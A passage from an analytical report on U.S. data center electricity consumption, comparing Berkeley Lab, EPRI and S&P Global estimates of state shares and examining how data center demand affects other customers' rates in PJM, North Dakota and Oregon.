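Companies may also answer more fully if they know that EIA will keep figures for individual sites confidential, and the agency plans to publish the results of Form EIA-872 only as totals. The senators' case for public data is strongest where people need to hold a particular company to its promises, such as a pledge that seven technology companies signed in March to pay for their own power and grid upgrades. Researchers can calculate data centers' share of a state's electricity sales without knowing how much any single company uses.

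### What a survey would have to ask

The disagreements over state shares come down to a few facts that data center operators know and outsiders have to estimate.

| Information needed | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Electricity bought during the year, from the meter | Do hyperscale facilities in Iowa and Nebraska really take 10 percent of sales? |
| Electricity generated on site | How much use is missing from retail sales? |
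| Facility type, under one definition | How much of Virginia's data center use is hyperscale? |
| State and electricity supplier | Which state's and which utility's sales belong in the denominator? |
| Facility capacity and opening date | Is 0.58 a realistic load coefficient? |

Data centers would need to report purchased electricity and on-site generation separately, because retail sales include only the purchases. If a campus used 2 TWh and generated 0.5 TWh of it on site, only 1.5 TWh would count toward the data center share of the state's sales.

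The survey also needs a rule for leased buildings. If a colocation company reported a building's total electricity use and its tenants reported the use of their own servers, EIA would count some electricity twice. Surveying only the building's operator would avoid this, but the operator would have to name its large tenants so that EIA could tell which buildings are hyperscale.

EIA's pilots covered many of these subjects, including annual consumption, on-site generation, facility type, floor area and year of construction. The agency could collect most of the necessary information on Form EIA-872 by keeping those questions.

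Publishing the answers by state may be harder than collecting them. In states with only a few large facilities, such as Nebraska and Wyoming, an operator could subtract its own use from the state total to work out another's, so EIA might have to withhold the total. The utility reports required by the new law could supply the missing totals, because EIA publishes sales totals from Form EIA-861 even when one or two companies account for most of the sales.

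## National models and forecasts divided among states

EIA's new survey will not produce results before 2027, so for now national totals come from models. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship, while EPRI, the power industry's research institute, starts from the power capacity of the data centers in each state. Their totals for 2024 nearly match, but only EPRI publishes results by state.

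### From shipped servers to electricity

The federal estimate that data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity, comes from Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*. The lab's June 2026 edition, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), puts the total for 2024 at 192 TWh, or 4.7 percent. Both editions leave out cryptocurrency mining.

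The new edition also lowers the estimates for earlier years. It puts growth from 2023 to 2024 at 14 percent, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023 instead of 176. Market researchers had cut their counts of AI chips shipped in 2023 and 2024, and the lab now assumes that AI servers answering users' requests draw less power.

The lab starts with data on yearly server shipments, which it buys from market research firms. It assumes that servers with AI chips stay in use for 5 years and conventional servers for 5.7, which gives 30.9 million servers running in 2024, including 4.2 million with AI chips. It multiplies the number of each type by an average power draw, adds storage and networking equipment, and multiplies the result by PUE to account for cooling and other overhead. The national average PUE was 1.45 in 2024.

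The average power draw of an AI server depends on how often it is busy:

average power = power when busy × utilization + power when idle × (1 − utilization)

The same server can use about twice as much electricity training AI models as answering users' requests. In an illustrative case, a server draws 8 kilowatts when busy and 2 when idle. The lab's utilization rates for 2030 are 80 percent for training and 20 percent for answering requests. At those rates, the server would draw an average of 6.8 kilowatts when used for training and 3.2 when used to answer requests.

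Nobody has good measurements of utilization for the servers that answer requests. The lab assumed 40 percent in its 2024 report and lowered the figure after industry experts explained that companies install enough servers for the busiest hours, which leaves many idle at other times. Raising both utilization and idle power to 30 percent adds more than a fifth to the lab's 2030 projection.

Shipments are uncertain too. Recent forecasts of AI chip shipments for 2030 are up to 50 percent lower than earlier ones, partly because each new chip is larger and draws more power. For custom chips such as Google's, the lab has only worldwide numbers and assumes that every chip goes to the United States. Google rents out some of these chips in Taiwan and the Netherlands, so the assumption makes the U.S. total somewhat too high.

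Counting servers includes machines in small server rooms that never appear on a list of data centers, a big advantage over counting buildings. But a shipment total does not show which state the servers are in.

### From state capacity to electricity

EPRI released its latest study in February 2026. *Powering Intelligence*, a brief on the results by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, estimates that data centers used 177 to 192 TWh in 2024, or 4 to 5 percent of the nation's electricity. The estimate is based on state-level data on operating capacity, which totaled 35 to 44 GW of computing equipment.

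The top of EPRI's range equals Berkeley Lab's estimate, but EPRI's total also includes cryptocurrency mining, so its figure for ordinary data centers must be lower than 177 to 192 TWh, perhaps considerably. EPRI's first study of the subject, *Powering Intelligence* (2024), estimated that mining used about 110 TWh worldwide in 2022, around a third of what ordinary data centers used.

Estimates for 2025 differ more. Berkeley Lab projects growth of 22 percent for that year, which gives about 234 TWh. McCarthy, a reporter for Canary Media, cites an Energy Institute figure of nearly 313 TWh, about a third higher. That gap is larger than most of the disagreements over individual states.

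### Why a national total is hard to divide

One way to estimate state figures is to divide Berkeley Lab's national total of 192 TWh in proportion to each state's hyperscale electricity use. Virginia has about 26 percent of the hyperscale use in the Harvard-led study, so its share would be about 50 TWh, or 36 percent of the electricity sold in the state in 2024. The estimate from utility records is lower, at about 36 TWh, or 26 percent of sales.

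The error is larger for Oregon. A proportional split would assign it 26 TWh of the national total, or 44 percent of the state's sales, while ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia estimate 14.0 TWh for 2025. Smaller data centers and server rooms are spread across the country much more evenly than hyperscale campuses, so the method assigns too much of the national total to states with many hyperscale facilities and too little to the others.

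EPRI avoids this problem by starting with the states. In a Q&A about the study, EPRI (2026) puts Virginia's current share at more than 25 percent, which agrees with the figure of about 26 percent from utility records. No other state has records good enough for a similar comparison.

### The 2023 list and the November 2026 list

According to a widely quoted ranking in EPRI's 2024 study, data centers used more than 10 percent of the electricity in six states in 2023. The table compares these states' shares with hyperscale data centers' shares of 2024 electricity sales. The hyperscale shares come from Aldern, except those for Nebraska and Wyoming, which come from the Harvard-led study's state totals.

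| State | EPRI: all data centers, 2023 | Hyperscale only, 2024 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 25.6% | 15.5% |
| North Dakota | 15.4% | No published estimate |
| Nebraska | 11.7% | About 10% |
| Iowa | 11.4% | 13.1% |
| Oregon | 11.4% | 18.6% |
| Wyoming | 11.3% | About 7% |

Four states are at or above 10 percent in both columns. North Dakota and Wyoming qualify only on EPRI's list.

The reason may be that, for some states, EPRI took lists of data center capacity and assumed the centers ran at full power all year. Its 2023 figure for North Dakota, 3,915,720 megawatt-hours, is exactly 447 MW multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year. Wyoming's figure is exactly 212 MW running all year, Iowa's 707 MW and Nebraska's 452 MW. Kansas and Hawaii have 8,760 megawatt-hours each, or 1 MW all year. EPRI may instead have rounded average loads to whole megawatts, but that seems less likely.

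Data centers do not run at full load all the time. With the Harvard-led team's coefficient of 0.58, North Dakota's share would fall from 15.4 to 8.9 percent and Wyoming's from 11.3 to 6.5 percent. Wyoming's data centers would use about 1.1 TWh, close to the 1.2 TWh the team estimates for the state's two hyperscale facilities. The load assumption is therefore enough to explain why Wyoming is on only one list.

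North Dakota is harder to explain. Its data centers may be colocation sites or other types that the Harvard-led team did not count. A commercial list might also have included sites that host cryptocurrency miners, although EPRI meant to exclude mining. EPRI no longer ranks the state near the top. *Powering Data Centers* (Wilson 2026), a slide presentation by an EPRI author, includes a chart that appears to rank states by their 2024 shares, with North Dakota twelfth, just behind Texas. The newer estimates include mining, so excluding miners cannot explain the drop. EPRI's 2023 figure for North Dakota was probably too high.

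Other EPRI figures for 2023 were probably too low. EPRI estimated 0.40 TWh for New Mexico, but Meta's Los Lunas campus alone used 1.14 TWh in 2024. It estimated 2.4 TWh for Ohio, while the Harvard-led team estimated 9.0 TWh for hyperscale facilities there in the year to April 2025. Growth over about a year could hardly explain such large differences, so EPRI's sources must have missed some big campuses.

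Omitting buildings lowers an estimate, while assuming that data centers run full-time raises it. In Iowa, applying a coefficient of 0.58 would cut EPRI's estimate from 6.2 TWh to 3.6 TWh, about half the Harvard-led estimate for hyperscale facilities a year or two later. EPRI's original figure may have been nearly right only because the two errors offset each other.

EPRI's figure of 11.4 percent for Oregon was also low. At the growth rate in the ECOnorthwest study, data centers would have accounted for about 16 percent of the state's sales in 2023. The Sightline Institute's low figure of 11 percent for Oregon may also come from EPRI.

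In Wilson's chart, Virginia, Oregon, Iowa and Nebraska have the highest shares for 2024, followed by Nevada, Utah and Wyoming. The top four are also the only states that reach 10 percent in the hyperscale analysis, where Oregon ranks ahead of Virginia. Because the two groups used different data, their agreement on the top four is better evidence than either estimate alone.

### A capacity figure mistaken for electricity use

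S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) gives another widely quoted figure, reporting that "grid power supplied" to American data centers reached about 64.4 GW in 2025. If this were average use, as the wording suggests, data centers would have used about 564 TWh that year, nearly 14 percent of the country's electricity. That total is more than twice Berkeley Lab's projection for 2025 and 80 percent more than the Energy Institute's figure.

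The error is even easier to see in Virginia. S&P Global expected data center demand there to rise by 27.7 percent to 16.6 GW in 2026, which implies 13.0 GW in 2025. At that level all year, data centers would use 114 TWh, more than four-fifths of all the electricity sold in Virginia in 2024. By comparison, data centers bought 28 percent of the electricity Dominion sold in 2025.

S&P Global's figures look much more like capacity. Dominion's and NOVEC's data center customers had contracts for 10.5 GW in 2024, not far below 13.0 GW a year later. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use about half of their grid connection capacity on average. Half of 64.4 GW over a full year is 282 TWh, which is between the two other estimates for 2025.

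The 64.4 GW also includes cryptocurrency mines, which matters most in states with a lot of mining. Energy Central's *Powering Intelligence* reports that Texas's total demand in EPRI's study is comparable to Virginia's when mining is included. Calculating a state's data center share from S&P Global's figures would require removing the mines and then applying a realistic load.

### What EPRI counts as built by 2030

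EPRI's forecasts depend on how many planned data centers companies will finish. EPRI divides projects into three stages and counts a different fraction of each in its scenarios.

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

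For a state with 1 GW under construction, 2 GW in advanced planning and 5 GW in early planning, the Low scenario would add 1.4 GW, the Medium scenario 3.0 GW and the High scenario 4.5 GW, if "most" means 90 percent. The state's total for 2030 depends mainly on projects that are not yet under construction.

Blanford and colleagues project that Virginia's share will rise to between 39 and 57 percent by 2030. EPRI's list of questions and answers gives 41 to 59 percent. In the Medium scenario, seven more states pass 20 percent: Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming. According to Energy Central, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico, Ohio and Pennsylvania pass 10 percent.

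Data centers' share of Oregon's electricity sales has probably passed 20 percent, since ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia put it at 23 percent for 2025. Blanford and colleagues call Virginia the only state above 20 percent "today," but their latest estimates are for 2024, when Oregon's share was probably about 19 percent.

Berkeley Lab's central projection for U.S. data centers in 2030 is 649 TWh, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. EPRI's range is about 380 to 790 TWh. In early 2025, the International Energy Agency used a method much like Berkeley Lab's but projected only about 430 TWh, which shows how much these results depend on the shipment forecast.

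The percentages are less comparable than the terawatt-hours because they also depend on how much electricity everyone else is expected to use. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh is 11.8 percent of a projected national total of 5,500 TWh. That total comes from a grid reliability organization that expects use outside data centers to grow by 24 percent from 2024 to 2030. EPRI's High scenario implies a national total of only about 4,600 TWh, of which 649 TWh would be 14 percent.

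### How well earlier forecasts did

Recent forecasts have been too low. In 2024 EPRI expected data center use to grow by between 3.7 and 15 percent a year. Berkeley Lab's figures show growth of 14 percent in 2024 and 22 percent in 2025. EPRI's new projections are about 60 percent higher than its old ones, and its new Low scenario is only slightly below its highest old projection. S&P Global raised its forecast of capacity in 2030 from 117.1 to 183.2 GW in less than a year.

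EPRI's state forecasts changed even more. In its 2024 study, EPRI applied the same national growth rates to every state and warned that actual growth would be uneven. Data centers used 0.2 percent of Indiana's electricity in 2023, and the study's highest scenario raised that to 0.5 percent in 2030. Two years later, EPRI's Medium scenario put Indiana above 20 percent. The earlier method could not have predicted this, because applying any plausible growth rate to a state with almost no data centers still leaves it with almost none.

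The new method improves on the old one by using actual projects, but it can overstate demand. Developers often ask for more power than they will use, or for power at sites where they may never build. Some ask several utilities for service to a single planned campus and then choose the one that can connect it first. If the same 1 GW campus is in advanced planning in two states, the Medium scenario counts 0.75 GW in each, or 1.5 GW in total for a campus that will use at most 1 GW.

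Even without duplicates, counting a fraction of each project suits a national total better than a small state, where the result can depend on whether a single campus gets built. In Wyoming, a 1 GW campus that drew 60 percent of its capacity would use 5.3 TWh a year. If it bought all of that from utilities, it could raise the hyperscale share of the state's sales from about 7 percent to 29 percent. One company's decision could therefore put Wyoming far above or far below EPRI's 20 percent line.

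Delays can also lower the 2030 share, because a data center that opens in 2031 instead of 2029 adds nothing to it. *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) cites Sightline Climate research that found about a third of the data centers scheduled to open in 2026 might open late or never, partly because power and grid equipment are scarce.

EPRI seems to expect data centers to use much more of their computing capacity in 2030 than they did in 2024. Its midpoints for 2024 are about 184 TWh of electricity use and 39.5 GW of capacity, so average draw was 53 percent of capacity. For 2030, the ratio is 77 percent in the Low scenario (380 TWh and 56 GW) and 68 percent in the High scenario (790 TWh and 132 GW). AI training could keep new data centers busier, which would justify some of the increase. But EPRI points out that new sites take several years to reach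 full use, and many of the sites operating in 2030 will be new. At the 2024 ratio, the High scenario would give about 620 TWh instead of 790.

According to utility records, Virginia's data centers used 36 TWh in 2024, and other customers bought about 102 TWh. If other customers' purchases stay the same, data centers would have to use 65 TWh in 2030 to reach the bottom of EPRI's range, a 39 percent share, and 135 TWh to reach the top, 57 percent. Dominion, which supplies roughly three-quarters of the state's data center electricity, forecasts 16.6 GW of data center demand in 2046, or 131 TWh at a 90 percent load factor. The top of EPRI's range would therefore require Virginia's data centers to use about as much electricity in 2030 as Dominion expects to sell to its data center customers in 2046.

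Dominion's forecast may be too low, and other forecasters are closer to EPRI. S&P Global expects Virginia's data centers to need more than 33 GW by 2030. If they drew 40 percent of that on average, as metered data centers in Virginia do now, they would use 116 TWh, and their share of the state's electricity sales would be about 53 percent. Still, the lower half of EPRI's range looks more likely than the upper half, because even the lower half requires data center use to grow by about 80 percent in six years.

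### Power that never becomes a sale

EPRI counts all the electricity that data centers use, whether it comes from a utility or on-site generators. Its 2030 figures are therefore shares of consumption, and the corresponding shares of retail sales could be much lower.

Marshall also cites the research firm Cleanview, which found that a third of planned data centers would have behind-the-meter power. If data centers used 20 of the 100 TWh consumed in a state and generated a third of their power themselves, they would buy 13.3 of the 93.3 TWh sold, or 14 percent. A state could therefore pass 20 percent in EPRI's forecast and stay well below it in federal sales statistics.

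The effect may be smaller in practice, because some data centers with their own generators also buy from the grid. Charley Daitch, chief executive of the data center developer Rowan, told S&P Global that his company uses on-site gas mainly to open sooner and runs it very little once a grid connection is available. Such a site would add almost nothing to electricity sales until it connected to the grid, so sales could jump in a year when the data center's electricity use barely changed.

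### The range of forecasts in the Northwest

Planners in the Pacific Northwest face the same uncertainty on a smaller scale. *Data center uncertainty is making power grid planning difficult, experts say* (Samayoa, 2026) reports on a study that 22 electric utilities commissioned from the consulting firm Energy + Environmental Economics. The firm expects new data centers in the region to consume about 3 GW by 2030. It also expects a 9 GW power shortfall across Oregon, Washington, Idaho, Montana and parts of Utah and Wyoming.

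The gap is three times the data center figure because most of it has other causes, including population growth, economic development and the closing of coal plants. Sylvan Energy Analytics, a Portland firm, reviewed E3's first findings and estimated the gap at 6 GW, possibly as low as 1 GW. Samayoa attributes that range to uncertainty about how many data centers companies will build and how much power those centers will use.

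These figures describe the hours when the grid is under most strain, so they cannot be converted directly into shares of annual sales. Elaine Hart, a co-founder of Sylvan, argues that data centers could shrink the gap by using less power during cold snaps and heat waves. The region could then avoid building power plants it would rarely need. Annual sales would hardly change, since a data center that cut its power use by half for 100 hours a year would use only about 0.6 percent less electricity.

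The main scenario in the Oregon energy department's long-term plan uses a fairly high regional forecast of data center growth. The department also tested a scenario with 50 percent less growth. Bayer told lawmakers in January 2026 that the state would then use 11 percent less electricity in 2030 and 14 percent less in 2050. Since half the growth accounts for 11 percent of the main scenario's 2030 total, all of it must account for about 22 percent.

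In the version with less data center growth, demand from other sectors still raises the state's total by more than 25 percent by 2030. But Oregon's other customers bought hardly more electricity in 2025 than in 2020. The data center share depends a good deal on whether their purchases grow, so the table shows the share in 2030 with those purchases either unchanged or 25 percent higher, and with data centers growing either as much as ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia project or half as much.

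| Data center growth, 2025 to 2030 | Other customers unchanged | Other customers up 25% |
|---|---|---|
| As projected (24.8 TWh in 2030) | 35% | 30% |
| Half as much (19.4 TWh in 2030) | 29% | 25% |

The share rises from its 2025 level of 23 percent in all four cases, though only slightly in the last. The projection predates Governor Kotek's October order to stop issuing permits for new data centers. That order makes the lower row more plausible than it was when the study came out.

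## What a high share does to other customers' bills

If data centers buy 25 to 35 percent of Oregon's electricity in 2030, other customers' bills will depend heavily on what data centers pay. Their payments could cover much of the cost of the state's grid, or households could pay for equipment that utilities built mainly for data centers.

### How a large customer changes everyone else's rates

A state commission decides how much an investor-owned utility (a for-profit electricity company) may collect from its customers each year. The total covers operating costs such as fuel and wages, plus a return on the money the utility has invested in power plants and lines, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (2026), a literature review from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. The commission then divides the total among classes of customers,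 such as homes, shops and factories, and approves rates for each class.

Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year and needs to collect $1.2 billion, so its average rate is 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then starts buying 2 TWh a year. The table shows three possible results.

| Situation | Data center pays | Cost of serving it | Other customers' average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grid has spare capacity | $160 million | $100 million | 11.4 cents |
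| The utility must build plants and lines | $160 million | $220 million | 12.6 cents |
| The data center pays its full cost but drives up the price of power | $220 million | $220 million | 12.5 cents |

When the grid has spare capacity, the data center pays $60 million more than it costs to serve, and the utility can collect that much less from everyone else. When the utility has to build new capacity, the same payment is $60 million less than the cost of service. In the last row, the data center's demand raises the market price of power, which adds half a cent to every kilowatt-hour the utility buys for its other customers.

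*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines cost shifting as one group of customers paying more than the costs it causes, which subsidizes another group. By that definition, costs shift onto other customers only in the middle row of the table. In the first row, the data center pays more than it costs to serve. In the last row, households also pay more because of the data center, even though it covers what it costs to serve. People who disagree about whether data centers raise bills are often talking about different rows.

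When data centers pay more or less than they cost to serve, the effect on other customers' rates grows with data centers' share of sales. If data centers buy 23 percent of a utility's electricity and pay one cent per kilowatt-hour less than they cost to serve, other customers pay 0.3 cents more per kilowatt-hour. With a share of 2 percent, they would pay 0.02 cents more. At the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative, where data centers buy more than 65 percent of the electricity sold, the same shortfall would raise other customers' rates by nearly 1.9 cents. A one-cent surplus would lower rates by the same amounts. Data centers' share of the utility's sales matters more than their share of the state's, because each utility recovers its costs from its own customers.

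### Prices rose less where sales grew more

In a March 2026 paper, Pyle and Simmons argued that data centers are not responsible for higher electricity rates. They wrote it for the Institute for Energy Research, a Washington think tank that attributes high rates to the policies of Democratic-led states. The paper lists no funder.

One paper compared the number of data centers in each of the 50 states with federal data on electricity prices. In 2025, electricity cost an average of 14.46 cents per kilowatt-hour in the ten states with the most data centers and 14.39 cents in the others. Prices had risen faster in the top ten since 2015, by 36.3 percent compared with 28.1 percent. But if data centers had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven, so the paper does not count it as evidence of an effect.

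The clearest result is that prices rose less in states where total electricity sales grew faster. Between 2015 and 2025, prices rose by an average of 20.0 percent in the half of the states with faster sales growth and 39.4 percent in the other half. The correlation between sales growth and price growth was −0.71, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. In the five states with the largest gains in sales (North Dakota, New Mexico, Texas, Oregon and Virginia), prices rose by an average of 13 percent.

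Bates White, a consulting firm, found much the same pattern when it compared states from 2019 to 2024. Texas and Virginia had the largest increases in electricity use and some of the smallest price increases, while California and New York had falling use and the largest price increases. Beer and colleagues at Energy and Environmental Economics (E3), another consulting firm, describe this work in a May 2026 study. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication.

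Berkeley Lab, which has no obvious stake in the result, has done the most careful work on state prices. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, by Wiser, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues, examines many possible causes of price changes, including storms, wildfires, natural gas and state energy policies. Beer and colleagues describe the lab's 2026 update as showing that average inflation-adjusted prices generally fell in the states where electricity use grew fastest, except in the PJM region, which includes Virginia.

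Donohoo-Vallett, King and colleagues at the research firm Rhodium Group also find that growth is associated with lower prices nationally, because utilities use their existing equipment more fully. Charles River Associates' *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026), which the investor-owned utilities' trade group commissioned, emphasizes how uneven the increases have been. Over ten years, rates rose about as fast as inflation.

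### What a comparison of 50 states can miss

The number of data centers in a state is a poor measure of their electricity use and doesn't account for the state's size. Texas ranks near the top by count, but its hyperscale facilities use only about 1 percent of the electricity sold there. A test based on data centers' share of each state's electricity sales would be much more relevant to how a high share affects other customers' bills.

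Low prices can also be a cause of growing electricity sales rather than a result, because data center companies look for cheap, reliable power, as Pyle and Simmons point out. In California, rooftop solar reduces the electricity that utilities sell and leaves them with fewer kilowatt-hours over which to spread their fixed costs. The state also has large wildfire costs. For both reasons, its combination of falling sales and rising prices is weak evidence of how data centers affect prices.

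Average prices can fall even when no household saves anything. In the example above, suppose the data center pays the $220 million it costs to serve, or 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, and everyone else still pays 12 cents. The average across all customers drops to 11.8 cents. In studies that use a state's average price for all customers, this drop can look like a benefit to other customers. The difference in rates between customer classes has grown in practice. Utility Dive reports that residential rates rose by 33 percent between 2019 and 2025, compared with 26 percent for commercial rates and 27 percent for industrial rates.

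A comparison that ends in 2024 also misses most of the increase in real prices since 2019. According to the same article, which summarizes Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), the national average price after inflation was 3 percent higher in 2025 than in 2019, and rose 2.6 percent in 2025 alone. Virginia and Texas, where real prices had fallen in earlier years, both had increases in 2025, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy.

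Finally, these comparisons treat each state as separate, but states in the same power market share its prices. If Virginia's data centers raise the price of power in Maryland, Maryland appears in the data as a state with slow growth and rising prices. That would make the link between growth and low prices look stronger, even though Virginia's growth had raised Maryland's prices.

### Counties and individual utilities

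A study that follows the same places over time avoids some of these problems. Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of the Georgia Institute of Technology compared counties before and after their first data center opened with counties that had none. According to a summary by Beer and colleagues, electricity prices rose about 5.0 percent more than they otherwise would have where the local utility served few other counties. Industrial rates rose 6.6 percent, and residential and commercial rates rose 3.6 percent each.

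This is some of the best evidence for higher local rates, but it may not apply to the largest data centers. The median data center in the study was only 10 MW, and the effect was weak or absent where utilities covered many counties. Yue and Zeng suggest that county data cannot measure the effect well for those utilities. Companies may also have chosen counties that were already growing quickly, and that growth could have raised rates anyway.

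E3 instead compared what data centers pay with what they cost to serve. Its 2024 study for a research agency of Virginia's legislature found that data centers were paying their proportional share of costs, with no significant shift to households. Amazon funded a later E3 study of Amazon data centers at four utilities, including Dominion Energy in Virginia and the Umatilla Electric Cooperative in Oregon. It found that a typical 100 MW data center paid its utility $3.4 million more in 2025 than the added cost of serving it.

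That surplus is fairly small. If such a data center drew 80 MW on average, $3.4 million would be about half a cent for each kilowatt-hour it used. At a utility with a 23 percent data center share, a surplus at that rate could save a household that uses 780 kilowatt-hours a month a little over $1 a month. Some utilities expect larger savings. In Georgia, data center growth should lower residential bills by $8.50 a month between 2029 and 2031, according to a forecast that Beer and colleagues cite.

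Beer and colleagues conclude from 11 studies that there is "no evidence" of past subsidies to data centers. E3 wrote two of those studies itself, and the reviewers acknowledge that few researchers have examined the question. The Amazon study also assessed each data center separately and did not model their combined effect on the supply and price of power. In its Virginia study, E3 warned that rapid growth could leave other customers overpaying until the commission updated its rates. The Virginia evidence supports the claim that data centers had covered their costs by 2024, but it is much weaker for the years since.

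### Capacity costs in the region that includes Virginia

The clearest evidence that data centers raise other customers' costs comes from PJM's capacity auctions. In these auctions, power plant owners offer to have their plants available for a future June-to-May year. When expected demand rises faster than supply, the price goes up for all the capacity in the auction, including the capacity that serves homes.

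The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives the prices from five auctions. The last column of the table shows the monthly cost for a household that needs 2 kilowatts of capacity, if its supplier buys all of that capacity at the auction price.

| Year of service | Price per megawatt per day | Monthly cost for 2 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $1.76 |
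| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $16.42 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $20.02 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $20.28 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $19.77 |

The last three prices would have been even higher without a temporary cap that PJM agreed on with the region's governors and federal regulators.

Monitoring Analytics (2026), the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, calculated what the auctions would have cost without data centers. It found that data centers raised the total for 2027/28 by $6.5 billion, or 65.5 percent. Utility Dive gives the same increase as 40 percent because it divides by the actual total of $16.4 billion instead of the total without data centers.

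The monitor attributes $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the July 2026 auction's cost to data centers. Over the last four auctions, it estimates their share at $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46 percent, according to Utility Dive. For the household in the table, 38 percent of the 2028/29 cost would be about $7.50 a month.

Most of this cost is due to data centers that had not opened when the auctions took place. Of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28, about $6.2 billion is due to data centers that companies expected to have running by then. If some of them open late or never open, customers will still have paid the higher price.

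E3 is more moderate about the first big jump, from $28.92 to $269.92. It attributes about half of the increase to growth in demand, and about 93 percent of that growth to data centers. It attributes the rest of the increase to retiring power plants, changes in PJM's rules and other causes. For example, PJM had lowered its estimate of how much it could rely on gas plants after several failed in a winter storm.

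Part of the disagreement comes from how the two calculations handle causes that work together. Suppose the price would be $30 with neither data centers nor plant retirements, $60 with only one of them, and $270 with both. Removing either one lowers the price by $210, so the two effects add up to $420, even though the actual increase is $240. E3's method averages each cause's effect over the possible orders of events, which gives each cause $120. The monitor's method is better for estimating what customers would have paid without data centers, while E3's is better for dividing responsibility among several causes.

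The auction totals also overstate what customers pay. PJM (2026) notes that utilities with their own power plants or long-term contracts are not exposed to the auction price for that part of their supply. Capacity was only about 16 percent of the cost of wholesale power in PJM in 2025, up from 6.5 percent in 2024, according to Utility Dive. Energy costs rose by more in dollars than capacity costs did, and the monitor's capacity estimates do not measure data centers' share of that increase.

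Dominion owns many power plants, which helps protect its customers from added capacity costs. Beer and colleagues cite a study by Charles River Associates, which found only a minor effect on Dominion customers' rates. Pennsylvania and Maryland had the largest increases among the northeastern states in the study. Virginia has the region's highest data center share, yet customers in neighboring states with much lower shares may be paying more of the added capacity cost.

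### Why North Dakota's prices fell

North Dakota's electricity sales grew 67 percent between 2015 and 2025, the fastest growth of any state. Pyle and Simmons report that the state's average electricity price fell by 6 percent, apparently before adjusting for inflation. After adjusting, the drop would be much larger.

The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth* gives two reasons why real prices fell in North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska. Wind and solar power served the new customers for less than the average cost of the existing system, and the added sales spread fixed costs more widely. Both households and businesses benefited. Hyperscale data centers take about 10 percent of Nebraska's electricity sales, so a high share does not have to mean rising rates.

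North Dakota is weaker evidence about data centers in particular. The state's electricity sales grew 67 percent from 2015 to 2025, so about 40 percent of its 2025 sales were new. EPRI estimated that data centers used 15 percent of the state's electricity in 2023, which was probably too high. Unless data centers grew very quickly after 2023, most of the new sales went to other customers, such as industry.

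A high share can lower bills in one region and raise them in another. Suppliers in North Dakota could serve new customers cheaply, while in PJM power plants were closing and new ones took years to connect, so additional demand there drove up the price for everyone. This difference fits the example at the start.

### Oregon's POWER Act and Portland General Electric

Oregon's legislature passed the POWER Act in 2025 to keep utilities from charging other customers for the cost of serving data centers. According to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Order No. 26-154* (2026), the act requires a separate customer class for data centers that can use 20 MW or more, with rates that reflect the cost of serving them. These data centers must also sign contracts of at least ten years and pay a minimum amount even if they use less electricity than planned.

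The commission first applied the law to Portland General Electric (PGE). Under the May 2026 order, large data centers must pay transmission and generation charges on at least 90 percent of the capacity they contract for. They must also pay the full cost of expanding the local distribution system to serve them, and exit fees if they leave early.

A data center that contracts for 100 MW but uses 50 MW would therefore pay those charges on 90 MW. This could be expensive for companies that reserve much more than they use. Data centers served by Dominion, for example, had billed demand equal to 44 percent of their contracted capacity in 2024.

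Portland General Electric (PGE) began charging new rates on July 8. Data centers' rates rose an average of 29 percent, while rates fell 1.3 percent for residential customers, 2.1 percent for commercial customers and 1.4 percent for other industrial customers. A typical household saves $1.91 a month, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers*.

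PGE's data center customers had been paying about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour while households paid close to 20, according to a watchdog group cited in *Portland General Electric’s data center customers to pay more for electricity* (Samayoa, 2026). That gap alone does not prove a subsidy, because a data center takes large, steady amounts of power and so costs less per kilowatt-hour to serve than thousands of homes on local lines.

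The new rates are better evidence because they show that households had been paying more than the commission's new method assigns to them. Two months earlier, Beer and colleagues had found no evidence of past subsidies, but whether the old PGE rates included a subsidy depends on how a commission divides the cost of growth.

### Who should pay for growth

Utilities have traditionally divided the cost of shared power plants and lines by each customer class's share of peak demand. PGE proposed dividing the cost of new plants and lines by each class's share of the growth in peak demand. In a hypothetical example, data centers account for 400 MW of a 3,300 MW peak but 240 MW of the last 300 MW of growth. If new equipment costs $100 million a year, data centers would pay $12 million under the traditional method and $80 million under the growth method.

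PGE wanted to count growth over the previous three years at first, and eventually over the previous ten. The Oregon Citizens' Utility Board (CUB), which represents residential customers, argued that a time limit would bring the subsidy back. A power plant can last for decades, so other customers would start paying for it while data centers were still the reason it existed. CUB's *Opening Brief of the Oregon Citizens’ Utility Board* (2026) also stresses that the law obliges PGE to serve data centers, however fast their demand grows.

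The best argument against charging large customers for new lines and plants built for them is that this equipment often later serves many other people. Beer and colleagues recommend crediting large customers when that happens. An alliance of large energy users also warned that charging for growth was a major change that could hurt existing customers, and asked for more analysis first. For example, a factory that expands after years of steady use could face much higher charges than a similar factory that does not expand.

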